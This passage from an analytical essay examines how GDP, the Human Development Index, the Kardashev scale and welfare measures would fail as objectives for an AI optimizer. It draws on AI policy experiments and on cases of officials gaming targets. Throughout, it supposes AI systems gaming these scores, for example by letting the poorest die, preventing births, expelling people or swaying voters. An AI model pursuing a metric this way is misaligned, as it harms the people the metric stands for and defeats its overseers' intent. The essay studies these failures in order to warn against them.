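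This shift matters to an optimizer because the scores have no ceiling. Starting from the leading scores of 2000, an AI could earn another 250 points by doubling either the energy each person uses or the power to destroy. It would choose whichever was easier, and the twentieth-century record suggests that weapons and computers are easier to scale up than energy use. The highest-scoring world would have enormous cities, arsenals and computer networks, but the index would not require its inhabitants to be healthy or free. Morris never offered the index as a target. He calls social development a neutral category and says that modern Japan's higher score does not make its people happier or worthier than medieval Japanese.

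Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, tested whether the features of large societies vary together. Using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, they coded 414 societies from 30 places on 51 variables, which they grouped into nine characteristics, such as population, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. They then looked for the weighted combination of the nine that best captures the differences between societies. This combination, the *first principal component*, explained 77% of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed to it about equally.

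The finding is fairly robust. Turchin and colleagues used relationships found in other regions to predict each characteristic in a given region. The predictions were very good for North America but poor for Southeast Asia and Oceania, where they had few cases. About 18% of the data points were missing, so they repeatedly filled the gaps with plausible values and checked that the result held. However, three of the nine characteristics measure size, and the researchers acknowledge that complexity has other meanings. Some Aboriginal Australian peoples, for example, have intricate kinship rules that the measure does not cover. The researchers also say that more complex societies are not necessarily better.

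Goodhart's law would apply to this score if it became a target. One of the characteristics it includes is the number of levels in the administrative, religious and military hierarchies. Large states needed those levels to function, but an AI rewarded for the score could raise it by adding layers of officials with nothing to do.

### How statisticians build GDP

GDP also began with a narrower purpose. During the Great Depression, the US government had little information about the economy it was trying to revive. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), a history by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, recounts that Senator Robert La Follette obtained a resolution in 1932 ordering estimates of national income. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the Senate received the resulting report, the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32*, in January 1934.

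In that report, Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its national income. Policy Research in Macroeconomics, a network of economists, quotes his examples of bad inferences: that a 30% fall in income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income is twice as well off. He wrote that such statements hold only with "a host of 'ifs'". The United Nations standardised national accounts in 1953, and its rules still include the warning. *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter of the 2025 edition of those rules, notes that people still use GDP as an indicator of well-being, although those who compile it routinely advise against this.

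GDP is the sum of *value added*, which is what each producer sells minus what it buys from other producers and uses up. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2.50, and the baker sells bread for $5. Total sales are $8.50, which counts the wheat three times. Value added is $1 + $1.50 + $2.50 = $5, the price of the bread. GDP therefore equals spending on final products: consumption by households, government and charities, plus investment, plus exports minus imports.

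GDP weights each product by its market price. A $5,000 handbag adds as much as a thousand $5 loaves, so GDP reflects the wants of people with money. Anything without a price, such as housework or clean air, adds nothing. If a flood destroys a town, statisticians add the rebuilding work to GDP but do not subtract the lost houses. An AI that maximised GDP would have no reason to prevent the flood if builders were idle. If they were already busy, the repairs would displace other output and the gain would disappear.

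### Data, AI and free services in the 2025 rules

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, the sixth version of the national accounting rules, extends them to the digital economy. According to the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter, data is an asset if a producer records facts in digital form and benefits from using them in production. Data is hard to value because firms mostly produce it for their own use. Few firms sell it, so statisticians usually value it at what it cost to produce. A company that hired twice as many people to collect the same data would therefore appear to have invested about twice as much.

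GDP, by contrast, understates the value of free services. A commercial search engine charges its users nothing, but advertisers pay for their attention and pass the cost on in the prices of what they sell. GDP includes the service only through those prices. It counts a volunteer-run encyclopedia at its running costs and leaves out the volunteers' work. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* says that GDP fell when WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, although users were better off. Households probably spent some of the savings elsewhere, so the overall fall may have been small. Still, an AI rewarded for GDP would have a reason to prefer a paid service to an equally good free one.

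The same rules count AI software as investment, but they record none when an AI program improves by learning on the job.

### An automated economy with few customers

Suppose AI and robots can do nearly all work. Most people lose their wages, and a small group owns the machines. In the old economy, GDP was 100, of which households consumed 80 and 20 went to investment. In the new one, GDP is 1,000. The owners consume 90, everyone else consumes 10, and 900 goes to building more machines. GDP has risen tenfold while most people's consumption has fallen to an eighth of what it was.

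GDP can grow without consumers ever benefiting, because investment and government spending count as final demand. Firms cannot raise GDP merely by passing services back and forth. If two AI companies each sell the other $100 billion of computing services a year and use them up in production, each subtracts its purchases from its sales, and together they add nothing. But if each sells the other $100 billion of new machines instead, the machines count as investment and GDP rises by $200 billion. The machines could then make weapons for a government, which would also count.

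The boundary between investment and used-up inputs is also easy to exploit. Under the draft rules, statisticians subtract the cost of a software licence of less than a year as an input when calculating the buyer's value added, but treat one of more than a year as an asset and don't subtract it. An AI could raise GDP by persuading firms to replace eleven-month licences with thirteen-month ones.

The accounts record what a buyer pays, whatever the motive, so they would count machines that never served consumers. An economist might object that investors would not keep paying for such machines. That may be true of investors who want to spend their profits eventually, but others may want growth or power for its own sake, and an AI told to maximise GDP could order the machines itself.

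Other totals in the national accounts do better, though none is a safe objective. Net domestic product subtracts wear and tear, so endlessly replacing old machines doesn't raise it, but adding new ones does. Household consumption excludes the machines, yet in this example it rises from 80 to 100 because the owners' spending rises by more than everyone else's falls. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) proposes reporting household disposable income alongside GDP. An auditor would also need that income broken down by group, as the draft rules recommend, to notice that most people had become poorer.

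### The case for growth

There are good reasons to value growth. Morris writes that for most of history, people had few ways to turn fuel into food. Since the nineteenth century, better transport, fertilisers and science have broken that limit, and people have become taller, healthier and longer-lived. Richer countries also tend to have longer life expectancies. But the demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only about 10–25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the gain came from improvements that helped countries at any given level of income, such as better public health. An AI could in principle deliver growth without those improvements.

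In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen makes the most careful case for growth as a goal. Cowen would maximise the sustainable growth of "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to GDP. The argument rests on compounding and on giving people in the distant future nearly as much weight as people today. Cowen calculates that if the US economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexicans were.

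Cowen's proposal already combines an objective with constraints, because growth must be sustainable and must respect nearly absolute human rights. Wealth Plus counts several things that GDP omits, but no statistical agency calculates it, and it still adds up value without regard to who receives it. Cowen favours redistribution only as far as it helps growth. This can justify a good deal of redistribution when an economy needs educated, healthy workers. It might justify very little in the automated economy, so people who own no machines would have to rely on their human rights.

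Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, make a similar case for energy. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls energy the foundation of civilization and proposes raising everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries, then increasing it a thousandfold. On this view, more energy means more people with better lives. The thousandfold increase alone would raise K from 0.73 to 1.03. Andreessen favours nuclear fission and fusion, but using that much nuclear power on Earth would warm the planet by about 9°C, according to the earlier estimate, so the plan would need to move most energy use into space.

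Andreessen values energy for what people can do with it. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, comes closer to valuing energy use itself. They argue that physics favours systems that get better at capturing and using energy, and that civilization should go along with this tendency. They profess no particular allegiance to biological life, so a future without humans could satisfy them if it used enough energy intelligently. Even if they are right about the physics, a natural tendency is not by itself a reason to want its result. People who value energy because it keeps them warm, fed and mobile have no reason to give an AI a goal that it could meet in a world without people.

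## Welfare indices that combine income, health and education

A welfare index combines years of life with income and other goods in a single number, so unlike GDP or the Kardashev scale, it measures gains in lifespan. Its designers must decide how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. These trade-offs attract little notice while people only use the index to compare countries. An AI that maximised the index would act on them, and would give up years of life wherever the same effort would raise the index more by increasing income.

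### Computing the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known *composite index*, a single number that combines several weighted indicators. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. It covers life expectancy, schooling and gross national income (GNI) per person. GNI is GDP adjusted for income that crosses borders.

According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. India entered the "high" category with an HDI of 0.700, the lowest value that qualifies. The table takes India's figures from the IANS news report *India's entry into high human development category follows 35 years of steady gains* (2026) and the bounds from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025).

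| Indicator | India, 2025 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 72.5 | 20 | 85 | 0.808 |
| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 13.0 | 0 | 18 | 0.722 |
| Schooling adults have had (years) | 7.3 | 0 | 15 | 0.487 |
| GNI per person | $10,332 | $100 | $75,000 | 0.701 |

Each index measures how far the country has moved from the lower bound toward the upper one. India's life expectancy index is (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808. For income, UNDP first takes logarithms, because it expects each extra dollar to expand people's options less than the one before. India's income index is therefore ln(10,332/100) / ln(75,000/100) = 0.701. Without the logarithms, it would be 0.137.

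The two schooling indices average 0.604. The HDI is the *geometric mean* (the cube root of the product) of the health, education and income indices: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699. Rounding in the published inputs probably explains the difference from the official 0.700.

Until 2010, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as an ordinary average, so a gain in one dimension fully made up for an equal loss in another. The geometric mean it has used since then penalises imbalance. A country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

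### What the HDI implies a year of life is worth

The trade-off between income and life follows from the formula. A 1% rise in the health index adds as much to the HDI as a 1% rise in the income index. If life expectancy is L, one more year raises the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20). If income is Y, one more dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/100)). The extra annual income per person that adds as much as one more year of life is therefore

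V = Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

For India in 2025, V is about $910. The other values below use 2023 figures from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025).

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of one year (V) | V as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | $688 | 57.6 | $35 | 5% |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $340 | 9% |
| India (2025) | $10,332 | 72.5 | $910 | 9% |
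| United States | $73,650 | 79.3 | $8,200 | 11% |

South Sudan's HDI would stay the same if life expectancy fell by a year and income rose by about $36 a year per person. The U.S. figure holds only for small changes because the HDI ignores income above $75,000. Americans already average $73,650, so no amount of extra income could offset the loss of a whole year of life expectancy in the index.

Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, objected to this soon after UNDP adopted the geometric mean. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that the HDI implicitly valued an extra year of life in Zimbabwe at $0.51. Zimbabwe's income was then $176 a head, barely above UNDP's lower bound of $163, so the logarithmic income term in the formula was almost zero. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore still raise its HDI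 with a little economic growth.

By contrast, the HDI values extra schooling at many times its economic return, as Ravallion (2012) points out in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. In India, one more year on both schooling indicators would add as much to the HDI as a 60% rise in income, though economists usually estimate that a year of school raises earnings by around 10%. The HDI counts years of schooling, not learning, so an AI that maximised it would have a strong reason to keep people enrolled even if they learned nothing.

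Francisco Rodríguez, who helped to produce the 2010 report, defended the index. Ravallion (2010) recounts in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez considered monetary values of life irrelevant to the HDI and thought it "incorrect" to calculate them. There is a good case for this view. The HDI is a proxy for what people are able to do, and a dollar does far more for someone in South Sudan than for someone in the United States. A low monetary value of life in South Sudan may therefore reflect how much each dollar matters to people there rather than how little they value life. The American value is over 200 times the South Sudanese one in dollars, but only about twice as large as a share of income.

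Ravallion replied that Rodríguez could not dismiss the trade-offs after agreeing that the old HDI was deficient because it held them constant. Ravallion is clearly right where an optimizer is concerned, because the formula determines the trade-offs whatever its designers intend. The puzzle also remains when the trade-offs are not expressed in dollars. The geometric mean makes the credit for an extra year of life proportional to the country's whole HDI. One more year would add about 0.0052 to the American HDI and only 0.0034 to South Sudan's. An AI that maximised the average HDI of all countries, and could lengthen lives in just one of these two, would choose the United States.

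Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which adds the dimensions together instead of multiplying them, so that poverty does not reduce the credit for longer life. Eduardo Zambrano compared this index with the HDI in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* and found that Chakravarty's has more sensible trade-offs but the HDI gives more sensible rankings. An index can do well on one and badly on the other because rankings depend on countries' current levels of income, health and education, while trade-offs depend on how a country's score responds when those levels change. Decades of plausible rankings are therefore weak evidence that an index would be safe to maximise. UNDP was once cautious about much milder uses. In its 1991 report, quoted by Sagar and Najam (1998), it saw "some way to go" before the HDI could guide "key policy decisions".

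### Exchange rates based on what people would accept

In *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (2016), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow derive their exchange rates between components of welfare from a model of people's preferences. They imagine a person who will live a whole life as a random member of some society. λ is the fraction of American consumption that would make this person indifferent between living in the United States and living in another country. If λ is 0.5 for a country, living there is as good as living in the United States with everyone's consumption halved.

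In a simple version of the measure, which ignores economic growth, the value of an average year in country i is

u_i = ū + ln c_i + v(ℓ_i) − ½σ_i²

Here c is average consumption, with the American level set to 1, and v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, which falls as people work more. The last term subtracts half the variance of the logarithm of consumption, because somebody who might end up poor would accept a lower average in return for a narrower spread. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Jones and Klenow set it to about 5 to fit estimates of how much Americans pay to avoid risks of death.

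Lifetime welfare is the value of a year multiplied by life expectancy, e. Setting the two lifetimes equal gives

ln λ_i = (e_i / e_US) × u_i − u_US

Suppose a country matches the United States in everything except that lives are 10% shorter, and u is 5. Then ln λ = 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, so λ is about 0.61. By this measure, losing a tenth of one's life is as bad as losing about 39% of one's consumption every year.

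Jones and Klenow applied a fuller version, with survival rates at each age, to household surveys from 13 countries. Some of the results, with the United States at 100, are:

| Country | Income per person | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 75 | 97 |
| France | 67 | 92 |
| Russia | 37 | 21 |
| Mexico | 29 | 22 |
| South Africa | 16 | 7 |
| China | 10 | 6 |
| India | 6 | 3 |

On Jones and Klenow's welfare measure, France makes up most of its income gap with the United States. Longer lives raise its score by 17%, more leisure by 9%, and a more equal spread of consumption and leisure by about 25%. The French consume a smaller share of their income, which lowers the score by 14%. Russia had a much higher income than Mexico but slightly lower welfare. Welfare is highly correlated with GDP per person, and Jones and Klenow find that mortality is the most important factor where the two differ.

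The measure also changes estimates of growth. In an earlier version, Jones and Klenow found that rising life expectancy had added more than a percentage point a year to welfare growth in much of the world.

The formula is based on preferences, but it still has the pattern that Ravallion criticised. Someone with a twentieth of American consumption has a u of about 5 − ln 20 = 2, so a year of that person's life counts for two-fifths as much as a year of an American's. This may accurately describe how much consumption each would give up for another year of life. But an AI deciding whose life to extend would need a further argument for choosing on that basis.

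### The worlds that score highest

The HDI reaches its maximum of 1 when life expectancy is 85 years, children can expect 18 years of school, adults have had an average of 15, and income per head is $75,000. Some countries have already passed some of these levels. Liechtenstein's income per head was $166,812 in 2023, and it could fall by more than half without changing the country's HDI.

Because of these ceilings, an AI has no reason to push income to extremes. But each indicator has its own ceiling, so the AI can sacrifice any excess above the ceiling on one indicator to raise another. In 2023, life expectancy in Hong Kong was 85.5 years, half a year above the ceiling, while adults had an average of 12.4 years of schooling. An AI maximising Hong Kong's HDI could move money from health care to schools, and the index would rise with the added schooling even if life expectancy fell by half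 a year.

The HDI also does not account for how income is distributed. UNDP uses the logarithm of average income, so who receives the money makes no difference. If automation raised India's average income to $75,000 and a few owners of machines took the whole gain, India's HDI would rise from 0.70 to 0.79. At the world's pace before 2020, a rise of that size would take nearly 18 years.

To deal with this, UNDP publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI, which discounts each dimension by how far the geometric mean of people's results falls below the ordinary average. The adjustment lowers Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. This version would reflect the inequality in the machine owners example, but it treats the dimensions separately. The score is the same whether half the population is poor and the other half sick, or one half is both and the other neither. An optimizer could pile every hardship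 onto the same people without lowering the score. UNDP acknowledges the flaw and explains that fixing it would require data on every dimension for each person from a single survey, which many countries lack. The separate Multidimensional Poverty Index does count overlapping hardships, household by household.

The HDI also omits nature. In 2026 UNDP introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, and countries with low HDIs score almost the same on it as those with very high HDIs (0.62 and 0.61). UNDP keeps the index separate from the HDI, so it could serve as a held-out indicator for an AI maximising human development.

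Jones and Klenow's measure has no upper limit. Maximizing it would favor a world with very long lives, high and equal consumption, and little work. That world is far more attractive than the one with the highest GDP, but the formula has no term for illness, freedom or the state of the environment. An AI could raise the score by keeping people alive in any condition, as long as they kept consuming.

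At the other extreme, the logarithm of consumption falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so below some level u becomes negative and each further year of life lowers the score. With a ū of 5, this happens at about 1% of average American consumption. Comparisons between countries rarely involve consumption that low. But an AI optimizing the measure could raise the score by letting the very poorest people die sooner, so it would need an explicit constraint against doing so.

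The measure also uses data from a single year and assumes that consumption will grow at a common rate afterwards, as Jones and Klenow explain in their appendix to *Beyond GDP?* (2016). A government that stopped repairing its roads and power stations and gave people the money to spend would therefore score higher that year.

### Who is counted in an average

Both indices are averages, and an average can rise without anyone becoming better off. In a town where nine people have a welfare of 10 and one has a welfare of 1, the average is 9.1. If the person with a welfare of 1 leaves, the average rises to 10.

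Moving people between countries can raise every country's average income without changing anyone's income. Suppose country A has two people with incomes of 10 and 20, and country B has two people with incomes of 30 and 50. If the person with 30 moves from B to A, the average in A rises from 15 to 20 and the average in B rises from 40 to 50. An AI that managed both countries could get the same result by redrawing the border.

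The easiest way to leave people out of the HDI is to prevent their births. Suppose a quarter of a country's people are children who earn nothing. Without them, income per person would be a third higher. In India, with the other figures unchanged, that increase would add about 0.014 to the HDI, nearly three years of progress at the old global pace. Killing people would be less effective, because statisticians calculate life expectancy from the year's death rates, which would jump. Sending seriously ill people abroad would lower those rates and raise the score.

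Using total welfare removes the incentive to exclude people. In the town of ten, the total falls from 91 to 90 when the tenth person leaves. But an optimizer can raise the total by adding people whose lives are barely worth living. A hundred people with a welfare of 10 have a total of 1,000, while 2,000 people with a welfare of 1 have a total of 2,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the view that a large enough population of the second kind is better.

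The choice between averages and totals greatly affects even ordinary statistics. *Population and Welfare* (2024), by a group including Adhami, Bils, Jones and Klenow, recalculates growth with credit for each additional person. By this measure, welfare has grown by more than 6% a year on average across countries since 1960, while consumption per person has grown by about 2%. Mexico moves sharply up the growth rankings, and Japan and Germany fall.

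Auditors could close the simplest loophole by tracking everyone who was alive when the AI took charge, wherever they later lived. This would expose an AI that had driven people out. It would not settle how large the next generation should be, because measuring an average or a total cannot answer that question.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early attempt to give a learning system a social objective, simulated a fixed number of workers in a small grid world. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins. They differed in skill and disliked labour. Over ten tax periods, a planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and shared the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learned alongside the planner, so they kept adapting to the taxes.

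The main experiments used the formula that multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity was the total number of coins earned, and equality ran from 0, when one worker had everything, to 1, when all workers had the same amount. In the first version of the work, released in 2020, this product was 16% higher under the best policy than under the next best, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

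Some of the workers avoided tax by alternating between periods of high and low income, which saves money whenever the tax rate falls as income rises. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest, a worker who earns 100 in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one who earns nothing and then 200 pays only 60. The planner still did better than the alternatives because it had trained against workers who behaved this way. A planner that assumes people will go on acting as they did before the tax lacks this advantage. But these workers could only do what the grid world allowed, while real taxpayers can also hire accountants, move abroad or lobby for exemptions.

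The objective would reward the planner for removing a worker who earns nothing, a flaw the experiment could not reveal. Suppose three workers earn 10 coins each and a fourth earns nothing. By the paper's formula, equality is 0.67, productivity is 30 and the score is 20. If the planner could remove the fourth worker, equality would rise to 1 and the score to 30. Productivity, like GDP, also leaves out how hard people work.

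### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI learn from votes how to share out money, to avoid writing a formula for welfare. Groups of four people played an investment game for ten rounds. One player received 10 coins each round, and in the unequal games the other three received as few as 2 each. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

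The researchers started with three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the three poor players puts in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
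| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

After playing under two different rules, people voted for the one they would rather use again. The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as these people had, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the most votes from the simulated players. This rule's payments were closest to those in the last row of the table, except that players got almost nothing back unless they put in about half of their coins. When new groups of people tried it, it won a majority against each of the three original rules. People also preferred it to the decisions of human referees whom the researchers had paid to win votes.

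The simulated players imitated recorded behaviour, so unlike the workers in the AI Economist they could not invent ways to exploit the rule. The real players could have tried, but they had only ten rounds to learn how. Maximising votes also does nothing to protect a minority, since three poor players can always outvote a rich one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They present the method as a way to design policies for people to consider, and do not propose that an AI should govern. Votes were a fairly reliable measure of the players' preferences, since the AI could influence them only through its payments. An AI that could talk to the voters might win votes more easily by persuading them than by designing a better rule.

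### Later work

Researchers have since made the simulated people more realistic. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues gave up to a hundred language-model workers incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics, and had another language model set the taxes. That model's tax schedules produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula, and letting the workers vote periodically on who should set the taxes raised welfare further. The households in Mi and colleagues' tax simulator are more realistic still, because they learn from records of real households.

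Koster and colleagues moved to a harder game in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). An AI lent money from a shared pool to players, who chose how much to pay back, and the pool could run out. The AI's objective was the players' total return. It learned to lend generously when the pool was full and to temporarily lend less to players who kept the money. This produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than simpler rules did. The researchers then studied what the AI had learned and wrote a similar rule that people could understand. Players preferred this rule to the AI's own, and outsiders can check it without having to trust the AI.

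## What officials and agencies did when indicators became targets

Governments and donors have long paid or promoted officials, teachers and health ministries for raising indicators. These groups have many more ways to cheat than the simulated taxpayers and laboratory players of the previous section. Economists have compared the reported gains with independent records.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

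*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding one task can damage another. Its main example is a teacher whose pupils need both basic skills, which tests measure, and reasoning, which tests do not.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work eight hours a day and does not mind how the hours are divided between basic skills, which are tested, and other skills, which are not. Pupils need both, so let the value of a day's teaching be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The school asks for four hours of each, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. Then it adds a bonus for test scores. The teacher may now work ten hours, but will spend them all on basic skills because only those hours earn anything extra. The value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. Even a tiny bonus has this effect, because the teacher had no preference between the tasks.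 The best contract here is the fixed salary, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

This example is extreme because the tasks compete hour for hour. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general version, the teacher would do some of each task anyway. If the test is free of noise, the best bonus for an hour on basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to pupils of one more hour on basic skills, B₂ is the value of one more hour on reasoning, and d is the time on reasoning that each extra hour on basic skills displaces. If B₁ is $10, B₂ is $15 and d is 0.4, the best bonus is $4. If d is 0.8, it is −$2, so the school should discourage test preparation. But d can be negative, because work on one skill may make the other easier to teach. If d is −0.2, the best bonus is $13, more than the $10 that the hour on basic skills is worth by itself. A noisy test makes the best bonus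 smaller because the teacher bears more risk.

In this theory, whether paying for an indicator does harm therefore depends on d, which differs from job to job. The model also allows for effort that goes into the figures themselves, such as manipulating accounts. For people who report their own figures, this may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

### Growth figures checked from space

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported GDP with the night-time light recorded by satellites, which tends to increase with economic activity. Martinez used democracies with reliable data to estimate how much GDP growth normally accompanies a given increase in light, and found that autocracies report more growth for the same increase. The results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, a country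 that grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%, and after ten years its reported GDP would be 14% larger than its actual GDP.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electrification, which might lead autocracies to produce more output for each extra unit of light. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), finds a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez adds that the excess is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can verify. Autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which outsiders can check. This pattern is stronger evidence of exaggeration than the controls are, because a difference in how economies use electricity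 is unlikely to produce it.

Night-time light is a good check partly because nobody is rewarded for increasing it. If aid were given in proportion to a country's brightness, its government could floodlight empty desert to receive more.

China's own accounts show the exaggeration. Local officials are rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets, and local governments collect the data. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen et al., 2019) compares the sum of the provinces' GDP figures with the national figure. The sum was 4–6% below the national figure in the mid-1990s and about 5% above it from the mid-2000s. Nearly all of the excess output was in industry, and the excess spending was in investment, which officials had targets for. By 2016 the provinces' investment figures exceeded the national one by about 13% of GDP, while their consumption figures matched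 the national ones. Local statisticians made the accounts balance by attributing the difference to net exports.

China's National Bureau of Statistics knew about the bias in local GDP figures and corrected for it. Chen and colleagues tested the correction against receipts from value-added tax, which firms have little reason to pay on output they never produced. The correction was roughly accurate until 2007–8. After that the local figures became less accurate, but the bureau kept subtracting about the same share. Chen and colleagues estimate that the growth rate from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official one. They also predicted local GDP in the later years from its pre-2008 relationship with night lights, electricity use, rail freight, taxes and trade, and this gave similar corrections. An auditor who estimates a bias once and keeps subtracting the same share will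 miss any later increase in it.

### Payment by reported results

In 2000 GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, began paying governments $20 for every additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It relied on the governments' own reports for the numbers. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared these reports with household surveys. By 2006 the 51 countries in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). GAVI had paid $290 million, when the survey figure would have justified about $150 million.

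The GAVI Alliance replied that surveys tend to give lower figures than official reports, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering each dose. It had chosen official reports because they arrive quickly and because it wanted to strengthen governments' data systems rather than build a rival one. It suspended further payments while experts examined the findings. Lim and colleagues had found that the payments widened the gap between surveys and reports, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. Poor memory could explain a constant gap, but it does not easily explain why the payments widened it.

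The scheme probably also did some good. The surveys show millions of additional vaccinated children, and an independent evaluation in 2007 found that the payments had helped raise vaccination rates. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, warned readers not to take the study as a condemnation of performance incentives in general.

*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) found similar inflation in school enrolment, though here it misled national governments. Many African countries abolished school fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil instead. Schools could now get money from the central government by inventing pupils, which they couldn't do under the old system. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, the Center for Global Development's summary of the paper, covers 46 surveys in 21 countries. Official enrolment figures exceeded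 survey figures by 2.4 percentage points before fees were abolished, and the gap grew by roughly another 10 points afterwards. In Kenya, schools reported rising enrolment, but the Center for Global Development found no increase in two independent surveys.

These governments' funding formula made enrolment a target, though they may never have thought of it as one. They then had worse information about their own schools.

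False records can also hide the people who most need help. Abhijeet Singh audited official test results in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, which tests about 7 million pupils a year. Cheating had severely inflated the results, especially for the weakest pupils.

### Pressure on the people who measure

Legally separating the measuring body from the people it measures may not be enough to prevent manipulation. China's local statistical bureaus are officially branches of the national bureau, but local governments fund them and decide who gets promoted. In 2012 the national bureau began having firms enter their figures directly into a central database. According to Chen and colleagues, local governments still found ways to skew the figures. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cites a harsher case, in which the Soviet state executed the officials in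 charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results.

An international body can come under pressure too. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments set targets for their own rank, and Russia's aimed to reach 20th place by 2018. In 2020 the Bank paused the report after irregularities came to light in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

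The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its report, released in September 2021, concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior leaders while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition and would have ranked 85th without the changes. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings. The Bank ended *Doing Business* the same month the report was released.

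*Business Ready*, the World Bank's successor to *Doing Business*, first appeared in 2024 and gives no overall ranking. It gives separate scores for a country's regulations, its public services and how efficiently the two work in practice. It combines expert judgement with surveys of firms, and it publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can recompute the scores. These changes remove the single number that governments competed over and make alterations easier to detect. The conflict of interest remains, because the Bank still depends on money from governments whose economies it scores.

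### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

A target can fail even when nobody falsifies anything. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity had chosen half of them at random for a prize scheme in 1998 and 1999. Teachers in the schools with the best or most improved exam results received goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21–43% of a month's salary. Nearly half of the 50 schools in the scheme could win.

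The charity did not want schools to raise their averages by pushing out weak pupils, so its formula included every pupil enrolled at the start. Anyone who missed the exam was given a low score, which was 15 out of 100 in most subjects. A pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25, and the average among those who took the exams was 38. A teacher could therefore raise the school's score considerably just by persuading absent pupils to take the exam.

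By the second year, schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula than the others. (A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil in the middle of the class up about four places in a hundred.) About two-thirds of this difference came from more pupils sitting the exam. The rest came from better exam results, which were at least partly due to exam technique. Schools in the scheme held more exam-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer. On a separate exam that earned no prizes, these pupils did no better than others.

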